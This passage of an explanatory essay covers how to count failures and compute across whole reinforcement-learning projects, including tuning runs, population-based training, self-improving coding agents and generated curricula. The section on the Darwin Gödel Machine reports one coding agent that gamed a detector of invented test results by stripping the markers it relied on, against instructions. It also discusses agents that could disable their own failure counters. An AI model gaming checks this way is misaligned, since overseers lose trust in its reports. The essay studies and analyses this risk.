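Suppose a fall in the warehouse company's padded training hall causes 5 dollars of wear, and a fall at work, with a box in the robot's arms, costs 500. The 10,000 trial falls, all in the hall, cost 50,000 dollars. Without tuning, each robot would have fallen 500 times in the hall and 10 times at work, costing 7,500 dollars. The tuning phase therefore breaks even by the seventh robot, rather than the twentieth, as it would if every fall counted equally. If the trial robots had fallen in a busy street and the final robots in the hall, weighting the falls by cost would have made the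 break-even point later.

Choosing the weights takes judgement, and sometimes no single scale is acceptable. A company that would not trade a broken arm for any number of scratched panels should list injuries separately.

Severity can also vary within one type of failure. Eckel and colleagues, who object that total cost hides long stretches in a forbidden zone, propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Take a batch $D$ of episodes that the agent collects during training. For each episode $\tau$, find the longest unbroken run of steps that incur a cost, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. Then keep the highest value in each batch and average over batches:

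$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\text{MCC}_D\right].$$

In an episode of fifty steps, a run of eight unsafe steps scores 0.16 and a run of three scores 0.06. Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training so that later caution doesn't dilute the result from the first third, where they expect the most exploration. They can also average over only the worst batches, which is called conditional value at risk.

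EMCC complements a failure count but cannot replace one, because it is an average. A project with 140 trial learners gets the same score as a project with one if all the learners behave alike. The cost rate, an older measure that divides all the costs in training by the number of steps, has the same limitation. EMCC also has little to measure in Lunar Lander, where a crash ends the episode at once. Speed at impact would be a better measure of severity there.

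Measures of total excess are easier to add up. Safety regret, which Toonen and Simão use for their navigation agents, is one example. Tomilin and colleagues use a scaled version called cumulative violation. If $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ steps, $d$ is the cost limit and $H$ is the length of training, it is

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{H\,d}\int_0^{H}\max\big(0,\ \hat{C}(t)-d\big)\,dt .$$

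Because the formula never goes below zero, low-cost stretches of training cannot offset high-cost ones. With a limit of 25, a value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5 per episode over training. Multiplying this average by the number of episodes gives the total excess, which a project can sum over its trial learners.

### What published figures leave out

Even for a single learner, a published safety figure may cover only part of training. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a safe learning algorithm, defines violation frequency as the share of training epochs, or rounds, in which the average cost exceeds the limit, counting only epochs after the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for comparing how steadily algorithms respect a limit once they have had time to learn it. As a count of harm, though, it can miss the most dangerous period, since robots like those of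 Bohlinger and Peters fall mostly before they can walk. An epoch also counts as safe if its average cost is below the limit, even when some episodes in it were far above.

Papers report less about the runs that preceded the published ones, though some now describe their tuning. *SB-TRPO* (2025) introduces an algorithm with one new setting, a safety bias, and reports choosing 0.75 for every task after a "light grid search" between 0.6 and 0.9. The competing algorithms kept their standard settings, apart from a cost limit of zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) used a search to choose settings for only one method, a competitor, because it had no standard values. The paper notes that the tuning budget therefore favoured the competitor.

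These statements help readers judge whether a comparison was fair, since a method can look better than others just because its designers tuned it more. To judge how unsafe the search was, readers also need the total number of safety violations across all those runs. The designers could easily report it, because the training software already records the violations in each episode.

Testing after training has become more thorough. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained each of eight methods ten times, used short tests of ten episodes to pick one saved version of the policy from each run, and then tested that version on 1,000 episodes. It reports the share of each method's 10,000 test episodes in which every state met every constraint, along with the single largest violation. The large separate test guards against selection bias, but on physical machines the 80,000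 test episodes across all eight methods would themselves be a large source of failures.

A final learner that goes on learning in use needs more than one such test, because its failure rate can drift. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* has a way to measure this. It divides the later part of training into blocks and compares the violation rates $p_b$ of the blocks. Some variation is due to chance even when the policy never changes, so the method subtracts the amount that chance would produce:

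$$\text{drift}=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_b[p_b]-\operatorname{mean}_b\!\left[\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n_b}\right]} .$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the overall violation rate and $n_b$ is the number of observations in block $b$. With a rate of 10% and blocks of 100, chance alone produces a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is five points, the drift is four points. A single value of $f$ can be misleading for a learner that drifts this much.

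Reporting standards are also becoming more detailed. Bista's textbook on deep reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists twelve questions that every experimental report should answer. Some cover how many random seeds the researchers used, how much training each method received, how they tuned the competing methods, and whether they report safety violations separately from reward. Others cover stress tests and access to the raw logs. For tuning, Bista asks researchers to state the range of settings they searched, the number of trials, the measure they used to choose the winner, and whether safety was part of that choice.

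The checklist has no question about how many failures happened during tuning. Bista treats tuning as part of the method, but mainly so that each algorithm gets a comparable chance to perform well. Still, a report that followed the checklist would contain much of the information needed for the whole-project count. The book also recommends several safety measures, including safety regret, the worst single violation, and recovery time, which is how many steps a system takes to return to safety after a warning. Researchers usually calculate these measures for the runs they publish. If they calculated safety regret for every run in the project, the sum would directly give the excess safety cost of the tuning phase.

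A full report would state:

- how many trial learners the project trained, including abandoned runs and preliminary runs to set hyperparameters;
- how often each one failed in training, counted from the first step, with the type of failure and whether it happened in a simulator, a laboratory or a public place;
- how many test episodes each one had, with what protection, and how many ended in failure;
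- how often an intervention rescued a learner, and how often the rescue did not work;
- the same figures for any comparison group;
- how often a final learner fails in training and in use, how many final learners the project expects to train, and how it estimated $f_0$.

Failures in simulation hurt nobody, but counting them is still useful because most safe learning methods are meant for physical machines, and CISR's designers suggest it for robots. Anyone who wants to run the search on hardware needs to know how many failures to expect, and the simulated count is the best available estimate.

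### Counting compute

The account for compute has the same form. If trial learner $j$ uses $c_j$ units of computation and a final learner uses $c$, then the project uses

$$C(n)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j+n c .$$

In Lunar Lander, the tuning phase took 210 million steps and each final learner took 1.5 million, so the published run makes up 0.7% of the total with one final learner and 6.7% with ten. The Frozen Lake search was smaller, with thirty trial learners of 110,000 steps each, so a single final learner accounts for about 3% of the total. Testing each Lunar Lander trial learner on a thousand flights of 200 steps would add another 28 million steps.

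CISR uses extra compute to get safer or better learners. It has no break-even number for compute, because a final learner trains for as long with the optimized curriculum as without it. The extra compute is modest in a simulator, but on a physical robot that acts fifty times a second, like those of Bohlinger and Peters, 210 million steps would take 49 days of continuous operation, even if the robot never fell.

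Outsiders know much less about the runs behind the large AI models that companies publish. The best estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute (US dollars) | Share on final training runs |
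|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar it spent on final runs. Z.ai spent about seven, and MiniMax spent between three and four.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that came out up to one quarter after each spending period, since companies pay for computation months before a release. For most models, they started from an estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into dollars:

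$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}\times\text{utilization}\times 3600}\times\text{price per hour}.$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. For the main stage of training, they assumed utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. With the chip they assumed, at 25% utilization and 2 dollars an hour, a run of $10^{24}$ operations costs about 2.2 million dollars. To see how much the assumptions matter, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges.

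The results are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs, and it could have cost between 5 and 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers payments to outside computing services but not hardware the company owns.

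The OpenAI figure is based on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year had ended. According to Epoch AI, the reports listed 3 billion dollars for training and 1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes 2 billion dollars of research in 2024 and a total of 5 billion. If the company had spread the cost over three years, the total would be 6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it.

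The shares do not show how much these companies spend on trial learners. The remainder includes small-scale experiments and trial runs, but also basic research, producing synthetic training data, and unreleased models. The "derisking runs" that a company makes to prepare for a final run are the closest match to trial learners. Epoch AI leaves these out of the cost of final runs but gives no separate figure for them. For OpenAI, the remaining 90.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share that went to trial learners.

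Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because chips wait between jobs and some jobs fail. If OpenAI's other work had run at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would make up about 17.5% of the operations rather than 9.6%. This difference matters for laws that set thresholds by training computation.

Newer sources update the totals but not the share that went to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, with more going to R&D the year before. It only repeats the 2024 finding on final runs. Epoch AI also cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, but the training figure does not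 separate final runs from the rest.

Better data may come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate their computation, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the model and the data. The log is meant to let auditors verify an agreement to slow AI development. If each entry also recorded whether the run was a trial or a final run and whether the model broke a safety rule, the log would supply both the compute account and the failure count.

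## Population-based training

CISR trains every student from scratch and discards it after scoring. Population-based training (PBT) trains all its learners at the same time, lets weak ones copy strong ones partway through, and keeps one of them as the final learner. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to make tuning faster and more reliable, and the method does not take safety into account.

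### Train, score, copy, perturb

A parallel search starts many runs at once with different settings and keeps the best, but no run benefits from the others. A sequential search, such as the Bayesian optimization in CISR, uses each result to choose the next settings, but it has to wait for runs to finish. Population-based training (PBT) shares results between runs that are still going, so the whole search takes no longer than one training run.

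Each member of the population has a neural network and its own hyperparameters. The members start with random weights and random settings, and then repeat a cycle:

1. The member trains with its current settings. In the team's reinforcement learning experiments, this stage lasted between one and ten million steps.
2. The program scores the member by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. If the score is in the bottom fifth of the population, the member copies the weights and settings of a random member from the top fifth.
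4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and the member goes back to training.

When training ends, the program returns the member with the highest score. The team also tried other rules for copying and perturbing without changing the cycle.

Because settings change during training, PBT produces a schedule of settings. Jaderberg and colleagues write the goal as

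$$\mathbf{h}^{*}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{h}\in\mathcal{H}^{T}}\ \text{eval}\big(\text{optimise}(\theta\mid\mathbf{h})\big),\qquad \mathbf{h}=(h_1,\dots,h_T).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $h_t$ is the settings at step $t$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible settings. Training with the whole schedule $\mathbf{h}$ of settings produces a network, and eval gives its score. Trying every schedule is impractical, since even three values at each of ten stages make 59,049 schedules. PBT instead builds one schedule during training by keeping the settings that have worked so far.

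In one experiment, the team trained 40 agents on each of 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. The best agents averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 agents with random settings that never copied one another. On some levels, PBT gradually lowered the learning rate. On a maze where the agent had to remember the location of a goal, it gradually lengthened the stretch of experience that each update covered. Agents trained with only PBT's final settings did worse than agents trained with the full schedule.

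Copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying both weights and settings helped most. In tests on Atari games, populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent improvement.

### Where the failures go

The failures in these experiments happened in video games. On real machines, it would matter that every member has to train before the program can compare any of them. The unprotected students in Lunar Lander failed about 834 times per million steps. At that rate, forty members training for a million steps each would together fail about 33,000 times before any weak member had copied a strong one.

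Copying can then prevent failures. In Bohlinger and Peters's experiments, nearly all the falls came before the robot could walk. If the other robots in a population copied the weights of the first one to walk, they would skip most of their remaining falls. Jaderberg and colleagues observed a similar benefit in DeepMind Lab, where agents copied others that had made progress through lucky exploration. A population can therefore fail less often than the same number of separate runs.

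Population-based training can lead to more failures, depending on how agents are scored. If a fall ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it would have earned afterward, so even a score based only on reward penalizes falling somewhat. But when risky behaviour earns more on average despite its failures, selecting agents by reward spreads that behaviour.

Suppose a company trains 20 robots in four rounds of 1,000 episodes. Ten have bold settings, earn an average of 100 points per episode and fail in 8% of episodes. The other ten have cautious settings, earn 90 points and fail in 1%. For simplicity, the failure rates depend only on the settings, and the copies are exact. After each of the first three rounds, the four lowest-scoring robots copy the four highest-scoring ones. The table compares a score that counts only reward with one that subtracts 200 points per failure.

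| | Failures with reward-only score | Failures with penalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Round 2 | 1,180 | 620 |
| Round 3 | 1,460 | 340 |
| Round 4 | 1,600 | 200 |
| Whole population | 5,140 | 2,060 |
| History of the winning network | 320 | 40 |

With the reward-only score, the bold settings take over, and the population fails more than the 3,600 times it would have without copying. With the penalty, a bold robot scores 84 points and a cautious one 88, so the cautious settings take over and total failures drop by 60%. Cautious robots score higher once the penalty exceeds about 143 points per failure. The first 900 failures happen with either score.

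The winner's own history contains only about one in 16 of the population's failures under the reward-only score and about one in 52 under the penalized score. When selection works better, the winner's history reveals less about the rest of the population.

Adding up the histories of all 20 final networks doesn't solve this. Under the penalized score, each history contains 40 failures, for a sum of 800. The actual total is 2,060, because the sum omits 1,500 failures from networks that the program overwrote and counts 240 others more than once as a result of copying. The company would get the right total by recording failures for each robot, whatever network it was running. In the whole-project count, all failures outside the winner's history belong to the tuning phase.

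The penalized score also needs enough data. A bold robot has a 43% chance of getting through ten episodes without a failure, so a score based on only the last ten would often not distinguish it from a safer robot. A program could instead count failures over the whole round without running extra episodes.

### Fewer members

Training a smaller population can reduce the tuning failures. PBT needs many members because it changes settings at random. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020) introduced *Population-Based Bandits* (PB2), which keeps the copying step but chooses the new settings with a statistical model. The model predicts how much the reward will improve under each possible setting in the next stage of training. PB2 then picks a setting by the same rule as CISR's search, with a bonus for uncertainty.

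The best settings change as training goes on, so the model gives less weight to old results. It multiplies the assumed correlation between two results $k$ stages apart by $(1-\omega)^{k/2}$, where $\omega$ sets how fast the effects of the settings drift. Old results stay fully relevant at $\omega=0$ and are useless at $\omega=1$. When several members need new settings at once, PB2 lowers the uncertainty bonus near settings it has already assigned, so the members don't all test the same settings.

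PB2 was the first population-based training method with a proven limit on its regret. Regret here means the improvement in reward that a member misses by not having the best settings at a given stage. The safety regret of Toonen and Simão instead measures excess cost. Under the proof's assumptions, PB2's average regret per stage shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

The original PB2 could model only settings that vary continuously, such as a learning rate, and still chose among categories at random. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues, 2021) extended it to handle both. The extended version first chooses a category, favouring those that have worked well recently, and then chooses continuous settings to suit it. One variant fits a separate model for each category, and another uses a single model that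 shares information between them. On Procgen, a suite of video games that tests how well agents generalize, agents did better when the model accounted for how categories and continuous settings affect each other. Some safety-relevant choices are also categories, such as Bohlinger and Peters's choice between stiff and soft joint controllers.

A smaller population causes fewer failures in each round. With four robots in the same mix, the warehouse company would have had 180 failures in the first round instead of 900. But PB2 still maximizes reward, and its uncertainty bonus draws members to untried settings, whose failure rates are also unknown.

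### More patient selection

PBT ranks members by their current scores, so it favours settings that raise scores immediately. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, show that this can lead PBT to lower the learning rate too early. Lowering it usually helps at first, but good schedules keep it high for much of training. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, networks trained with PBT's schedules reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

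Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups that develop settings for different parts of training. The group responsible for the last part uses the ordinary score. Each earlier group uses a score that rewards its networks for improving quickly under the next group's settings. To measure this, extra learners called evaluators copy a network from one group and the best settings from the next, and train for a while. If an evaluator outperforms the member whose settings it borrowed, that member copies the evaluator's weights. FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%, almost matching hand tuning.

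Greedy selection could also undermine a penalty for failures. A robot that explores more may fall more at first but walk sooner. If the penalty is heavy, greedy selection might overwrite that robot with a copy of one that hardly moves, much like the FOCOPS agent that stayed within its cost limit but barely learned. Giving members more time before selection avoids this, but it also gives dangerous ones longer to do damage.

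The evaluators also add failures. Dalibard and Jaderberg recommend three evaluators for every four members of the earlier groups. Their experiments with 50 learners used 32 members in four groups of eight, plus 18 evaluators. On physical robots, failures by any of the 50 would count toward the safety cost.

### Risk and safety constraints in the search

Another line of work changes what the search tries to maximize. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, look for settings that work reliably. AutoRL is the automation of design choices in reinforcement learning, including tuning. Their method, ERAHBO, does not use a population that copies weights. It trains separate agents with each setting $x$ and seeks

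$$x^{*}\in\arg\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}\big[J(\pi)\big].$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a finished policy. The average and variance are over repeated training runs with the same setting, and $\alpha$ measures how much the user dislikes variation. With $\alpha=1$, a setting whose runs average 10 with a variance of 4 scores 6, which is lower than the 8 scored by a setting whose runs average 9 with a variance of 1.

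Estimating a variance takes repeated runs, so ERAHBO trains at least two agents per setting and at most 20. It stops early once even an optimistic estimate for that setting falls below a cautious estimate for the best one so far. Che and colleagues compared ERAHBO with three other searches on 19 combinations of algorithm and task. ERAHBO's average rank was 1.79, where 1 is the best possible. GP-UCB, the algorithm CISR uses, averaged 3.42 in a version that ran every setting 20 times but ignored variance.

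ERAHBO measures risk as variance between runs, which differs from the risk of failure. If every robot trained with a certain setting fell exactly 300 times in training and then walked equally well, the variance would be zero and ERAHBO would register no risk. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not directly target rare bad outcomes or failure probabilities. Each repeated run also adds a trial learner. To compare the methods, the team first recorded 50 runs for each of 512 settings on every combination, about 486,000 runs in all, and then ran the searches on these recordings.

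Versions of PBT with an explicit limit on safety violations seem to be very rare, if any exist. The closest is *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023), which ranks members on several goals at once. One member dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and the ranking favours members that few others dominate. The experiments paired accuracy with fairness, accuracy with resistance to adversarial attack, and precision with recall. A team could use high reward and few failures as the two goals, and would then not need to choose a penalty in advance. In the warehouse, neither the bold robots nor the cautious ones would dominate the other, so both settings could survive and the company could choose between them at the end. But the bold robots would keep failing in the meantime, because a trade-off between goals does not limit the number of failures.

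*Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) trains a single learner and solves a CMDP by turning the cost limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. It also tunes the setting that controls how random the agent's actions are, by calculating how small changes to it affect the result. This avoids training a population to compare settings, but the learner still has to explore.

### Populations of coding agents

Population search now also works on programs built around language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to improve a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. Their system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it relies on a test instead of a proof.

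The search begins with an archive that contains one simple agent. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from the archive, and a separate language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests an improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make the change, which produces a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise, the program discards it. The agents' underlying language model stays the same throughout.

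The chance of choosing agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely.

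The main run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each. About 41 of the 80 could still edit code. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The archive makes this search less greedy than PBT, which overwrites weak members. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues got 39.7% when they always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, and 23% when they kept only the latest working agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full set. Selection bias could explain this gap.

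A coding agent can run harmful commands, so the team ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. They also limited running time and network access, monitored the code changes, and did not use the finished agents for real work. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But the score measured only coding success, and they warn that a search like this could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations if the tests do not cover it.

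A second experiment showed that a search can produce agents that game a safety score. The language model sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run, and the team asked the system to fix this. They scored each agent with a program that looked for signs of invented results. Over 150 iterations, one agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions forbade this. The team had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that such gaming was more common when the code was not hidden.

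Including a failure count in the score could encourage the same trick. A robot's control policy usually cannot alter the sensor that records its falls, but an agent that edits its own code may be able to disable whatever counts its failures. It would then look like the safest member of the population and pass on its code. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, the record of every code change made the cheating easy to catch. Ordinary PBT keeps no such record of members it overwrites unless the engineers add one.

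Several successors appeared or developed further in 2026. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves coding agents by comparison.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the most direct successor to the original system. In the original, researchers wrote the step that suggests improvements, and the agents could not change it. A hyperagent can rewrite that step too. After 100 iterations, the best agents typically predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers with 71% accuracy. The first agent had scored zero, partly because it did not give answers in the required format.

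In the same runs, the hyperagents also wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. To score each hyperagent, the program trained the robot up to six times with that hyperagent's reward function, so a run of 100 iterations could involve about 600 robot training runs. This adds a third level to the search, since the program compares hyperagents, each hyperagent designs a reward function, and the robots trained with that function may fall. With a real robot, falls during this training would make up most of the failures counted.

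*Hyperagents* again ran its agents in sandboxes, this time without general access to outside networks, and released the logs for others to audit. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the program scored them or chose parents. They also never saw the final test tasks, but the paper acknowledges that this "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", the score that guides the search.

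## Curricula that generate their own training environments

CISR and population-based training change how an agent learns a task that people have supplied. An algorithm can also build the task, for example by laying out the maze an agent must cross or the ground a robot must walk on. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues call this unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Developers write a simulator but leave some features open, such as the positions of objects in a warehouse bin, and the algorithm sets those features to suit the learner's current ability.

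The simplest algorithm places a maze's blocks at random, which researchers call domain randomization, but random blocks rarely form anything like a maze. Another option is to train a designer to minimize the learner's reward, but such a designer learns to wall off the goal, and the learner gains nothing from an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues wanted solvable mazes that the learner could not yet solve.

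### A designer and two learners

Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. A designer builds an environment, and a learner and a second learner each try it several times. The designer's reward is the regret, the gap between the two learners' returns:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta)=U^{\theta}(\pi^{A})-U^{\theta}(\pi^{P}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the features the designer chose, $\pi^{P}$ is the learner's policy, and $\pi^{A}$ is the second learner's policy. $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the environment with those features, with later rewards counting slightly less. To reduce noise, the program uses the second learner's best attempt and the learner's average. This regret is separate from safety regret.

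In the maze experiments, the designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13 by 13 grid. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of a possible $T$ gets a reward of $1-0.9M/T$, and an agent that never reaches it gets 0. Suppose $T$ is 250 and the designer tries four mazes.

| Maze | Second learner's best attempt | Learner's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.964 (10 steps) | 0.964 (10 steps) | 0 |
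| One wall with a gap | 0.91 (25 steps) | 0 (never arrives) | 0.91 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.64 (100 steps) | 0 (never arrives) | 0.64 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that only the second learner can solve, because a short path brings the second learner a high reward. Once the first learner masters such mazes, the regret on them drops to zero, and the designer has to build harder ones.

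Dennis and colleagues prove that if training settles into an equilibrium, the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret. In this equilibrium, the learner cannot improve alone, and the designer and second learner cannot improve together.

An example from the paper suggests why this could make an agent safer. One policy earns 75 points in each of five environments. Five other policies each earn 100 points in four of the environments and 0 in the remaining one. Training on random environments favours these five because they average 80 points. Minimizing worst-case regret selects the first policy, because it is never more than 25 points short of the best possible result, while each of the others falls 100 points short in one environment. In practice, training with several agents may never reach an equilibrium.

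On mazes designed by people, learners trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another difficult maze in 18%. Learners trained on random mazes solved neither. Learners whose designer simply minimized their reward solved the labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved the other maze.

The second learner only shows what is achievable. It has no use after training, so it is as disposable as a trial learner, although it trains alongside the final learner rather than before it. The team also tried letting whichever agent did better supply the comparison, but this worked less well than always using the second learner. Because both agents attempt every maze, the whole-project failure count should include the second learner's failures.

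PAIRED had an ordinary tuning phase too. Dennis and colleagues ran a grid search over five settings, and even two values for each would make 32 combinations, each with two learners. One setting was whether the designer filled the maze square by square or chose locations for a limited number of blocks. With the square-by-square method, the average solved path was 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the other method. The team attributes this to untrained designers building mostly impossible mazes when they work square by square, which leaves both the learners and the designer with nothing to learn from.

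### Replaying and editing hard levels

Training the designer is difficult, and later methods don't use one. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced PLR, which records the environments, or levels, an agent has visited. It scores each level by how much the agent could still learn from it and replays high-scoring levels more often. It also favours levels the agent has not visited for a while, since their scores may be out of date. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified PLR to give it a guarantee like PAIRED's. In this version, the agent first tries each new level without learning from it, and trains only on levels that score well enough to keep.

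PLR can only select among randomly generated levels. ACCEL, a method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits them. It takes a level with high regret, adds or removes a few obstacles, and keeps the new version if it also has high regret. Over many rounds, empty rooms turn into complicated mazes. On mazes much larger than those used in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while the other methods, including PAIRED, failed.

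Neither method needs a second learner. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that these methods estimate regret because calculating it exactly requires the best possible policy for each level, which nobody has. ACCEL uses the amount by which the agent's rewards exceed its own predictions. A newer alternative prioritises levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

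Removing the second learner eliminates its failures, but the test attempts add others. The agent must attempt each new or edited level at least once without learning from it, and a count that covered only training episodes would miss any failures in those attempts. Even so, ACCEL produced terrain of similar difficulty with a single agent and less than 0.5% as many simulated steps as POET, an earlier method that evolves a population of walking agents together with their terrain.

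Part of ACCEL's advantage comes from starting with simple levels, especially in the walking task. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) examines the role of an easy start for four-legged robots, and its comparisons include easy and mixed random terrain. If an easy start provides most of the benefit, developers could get it without searching for levels on which the robot falls.

### A robot hand in thousands of simulated worlds

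*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used a generated curriculum to train a robot hand's policy entirely in simulation. The method, automatic domain randomization (ADR), starts with one simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. It gives each physical property, such as friction or the size of the cube, a lower and an upper bound, and gradually moves the bounds apart.

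To decide when to move a bound, ADR sets one property to that bound, draws the others at random from their current ranges, and records how well the policy performs. After enough tests it takes the average performance $\bar p$ and updates the bound. For an upper bound $\phi$, the rule is

$$\phi\leftarrow\begin{cases}\phi+\Delta & \text{if } \bar p\ge t_H,\\ \phi-\Delta & \text{if } \bar p\le t_L,\\ \phi & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

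where $\Delta$ is the size of one adjustment, and $t_H$ and $t_L$ are the thresholds for good and poor performance. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube weighed anywhere from 36 to 158 grams.

Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That total includes much of the tuning phase, because the team kept changing the simulator, hyperparameters and network during training, and transferred the old policy's skill to each new network. At one dropped cube per simulated hour, that would be about 114 million drops.

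The team then gave the best policy ten trials on the real hand. Starting from a solved cube, the hand had to carry out a scramble of 26 quarter turns, which is as hard as solving a cube that needs 26. It completed the scramble in two trials and at least half of it in six. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the scramble, and it got halfway in two trials out of ten.

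### Failures as a product of the search

In ordinary training, failures become rarer as the agent improves, as they did with Bohlinger and Peters's walking robots. A designer rewarded for the agent's regret counteracts this decline by replacing each level the agent has mastered with one it still fails.

Suppose the warehouse company trains a robot for 10,000 episodes on random floors and it falls in 2% of them, or 200 times. If a designer instead always finds floors on which the robot falls half the time, the robot falls 5,000 times. If this harder training lowers the robot's failure rate at work from 2% to 1%, the robot has to complete 480,000 episodes at work before the company has avoided as many falls as the designer added. The 4,800 additional falls use only computing time in a simulator, but on a real floor they could destroy several robots.

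An agent can have regret without failing, for example by reaching its goal slowly. But when a crash ends the episode and forfeits the reward, the highest-regret levels tend to be those where the agent crashes. ADR is milder than PAIRED in this respect, because it widens a range only after the policy performs well at its edge and narrows the range when the policy performs poorly. Its lower threshold limits how hard the conditions become but does not limit the number of drops.

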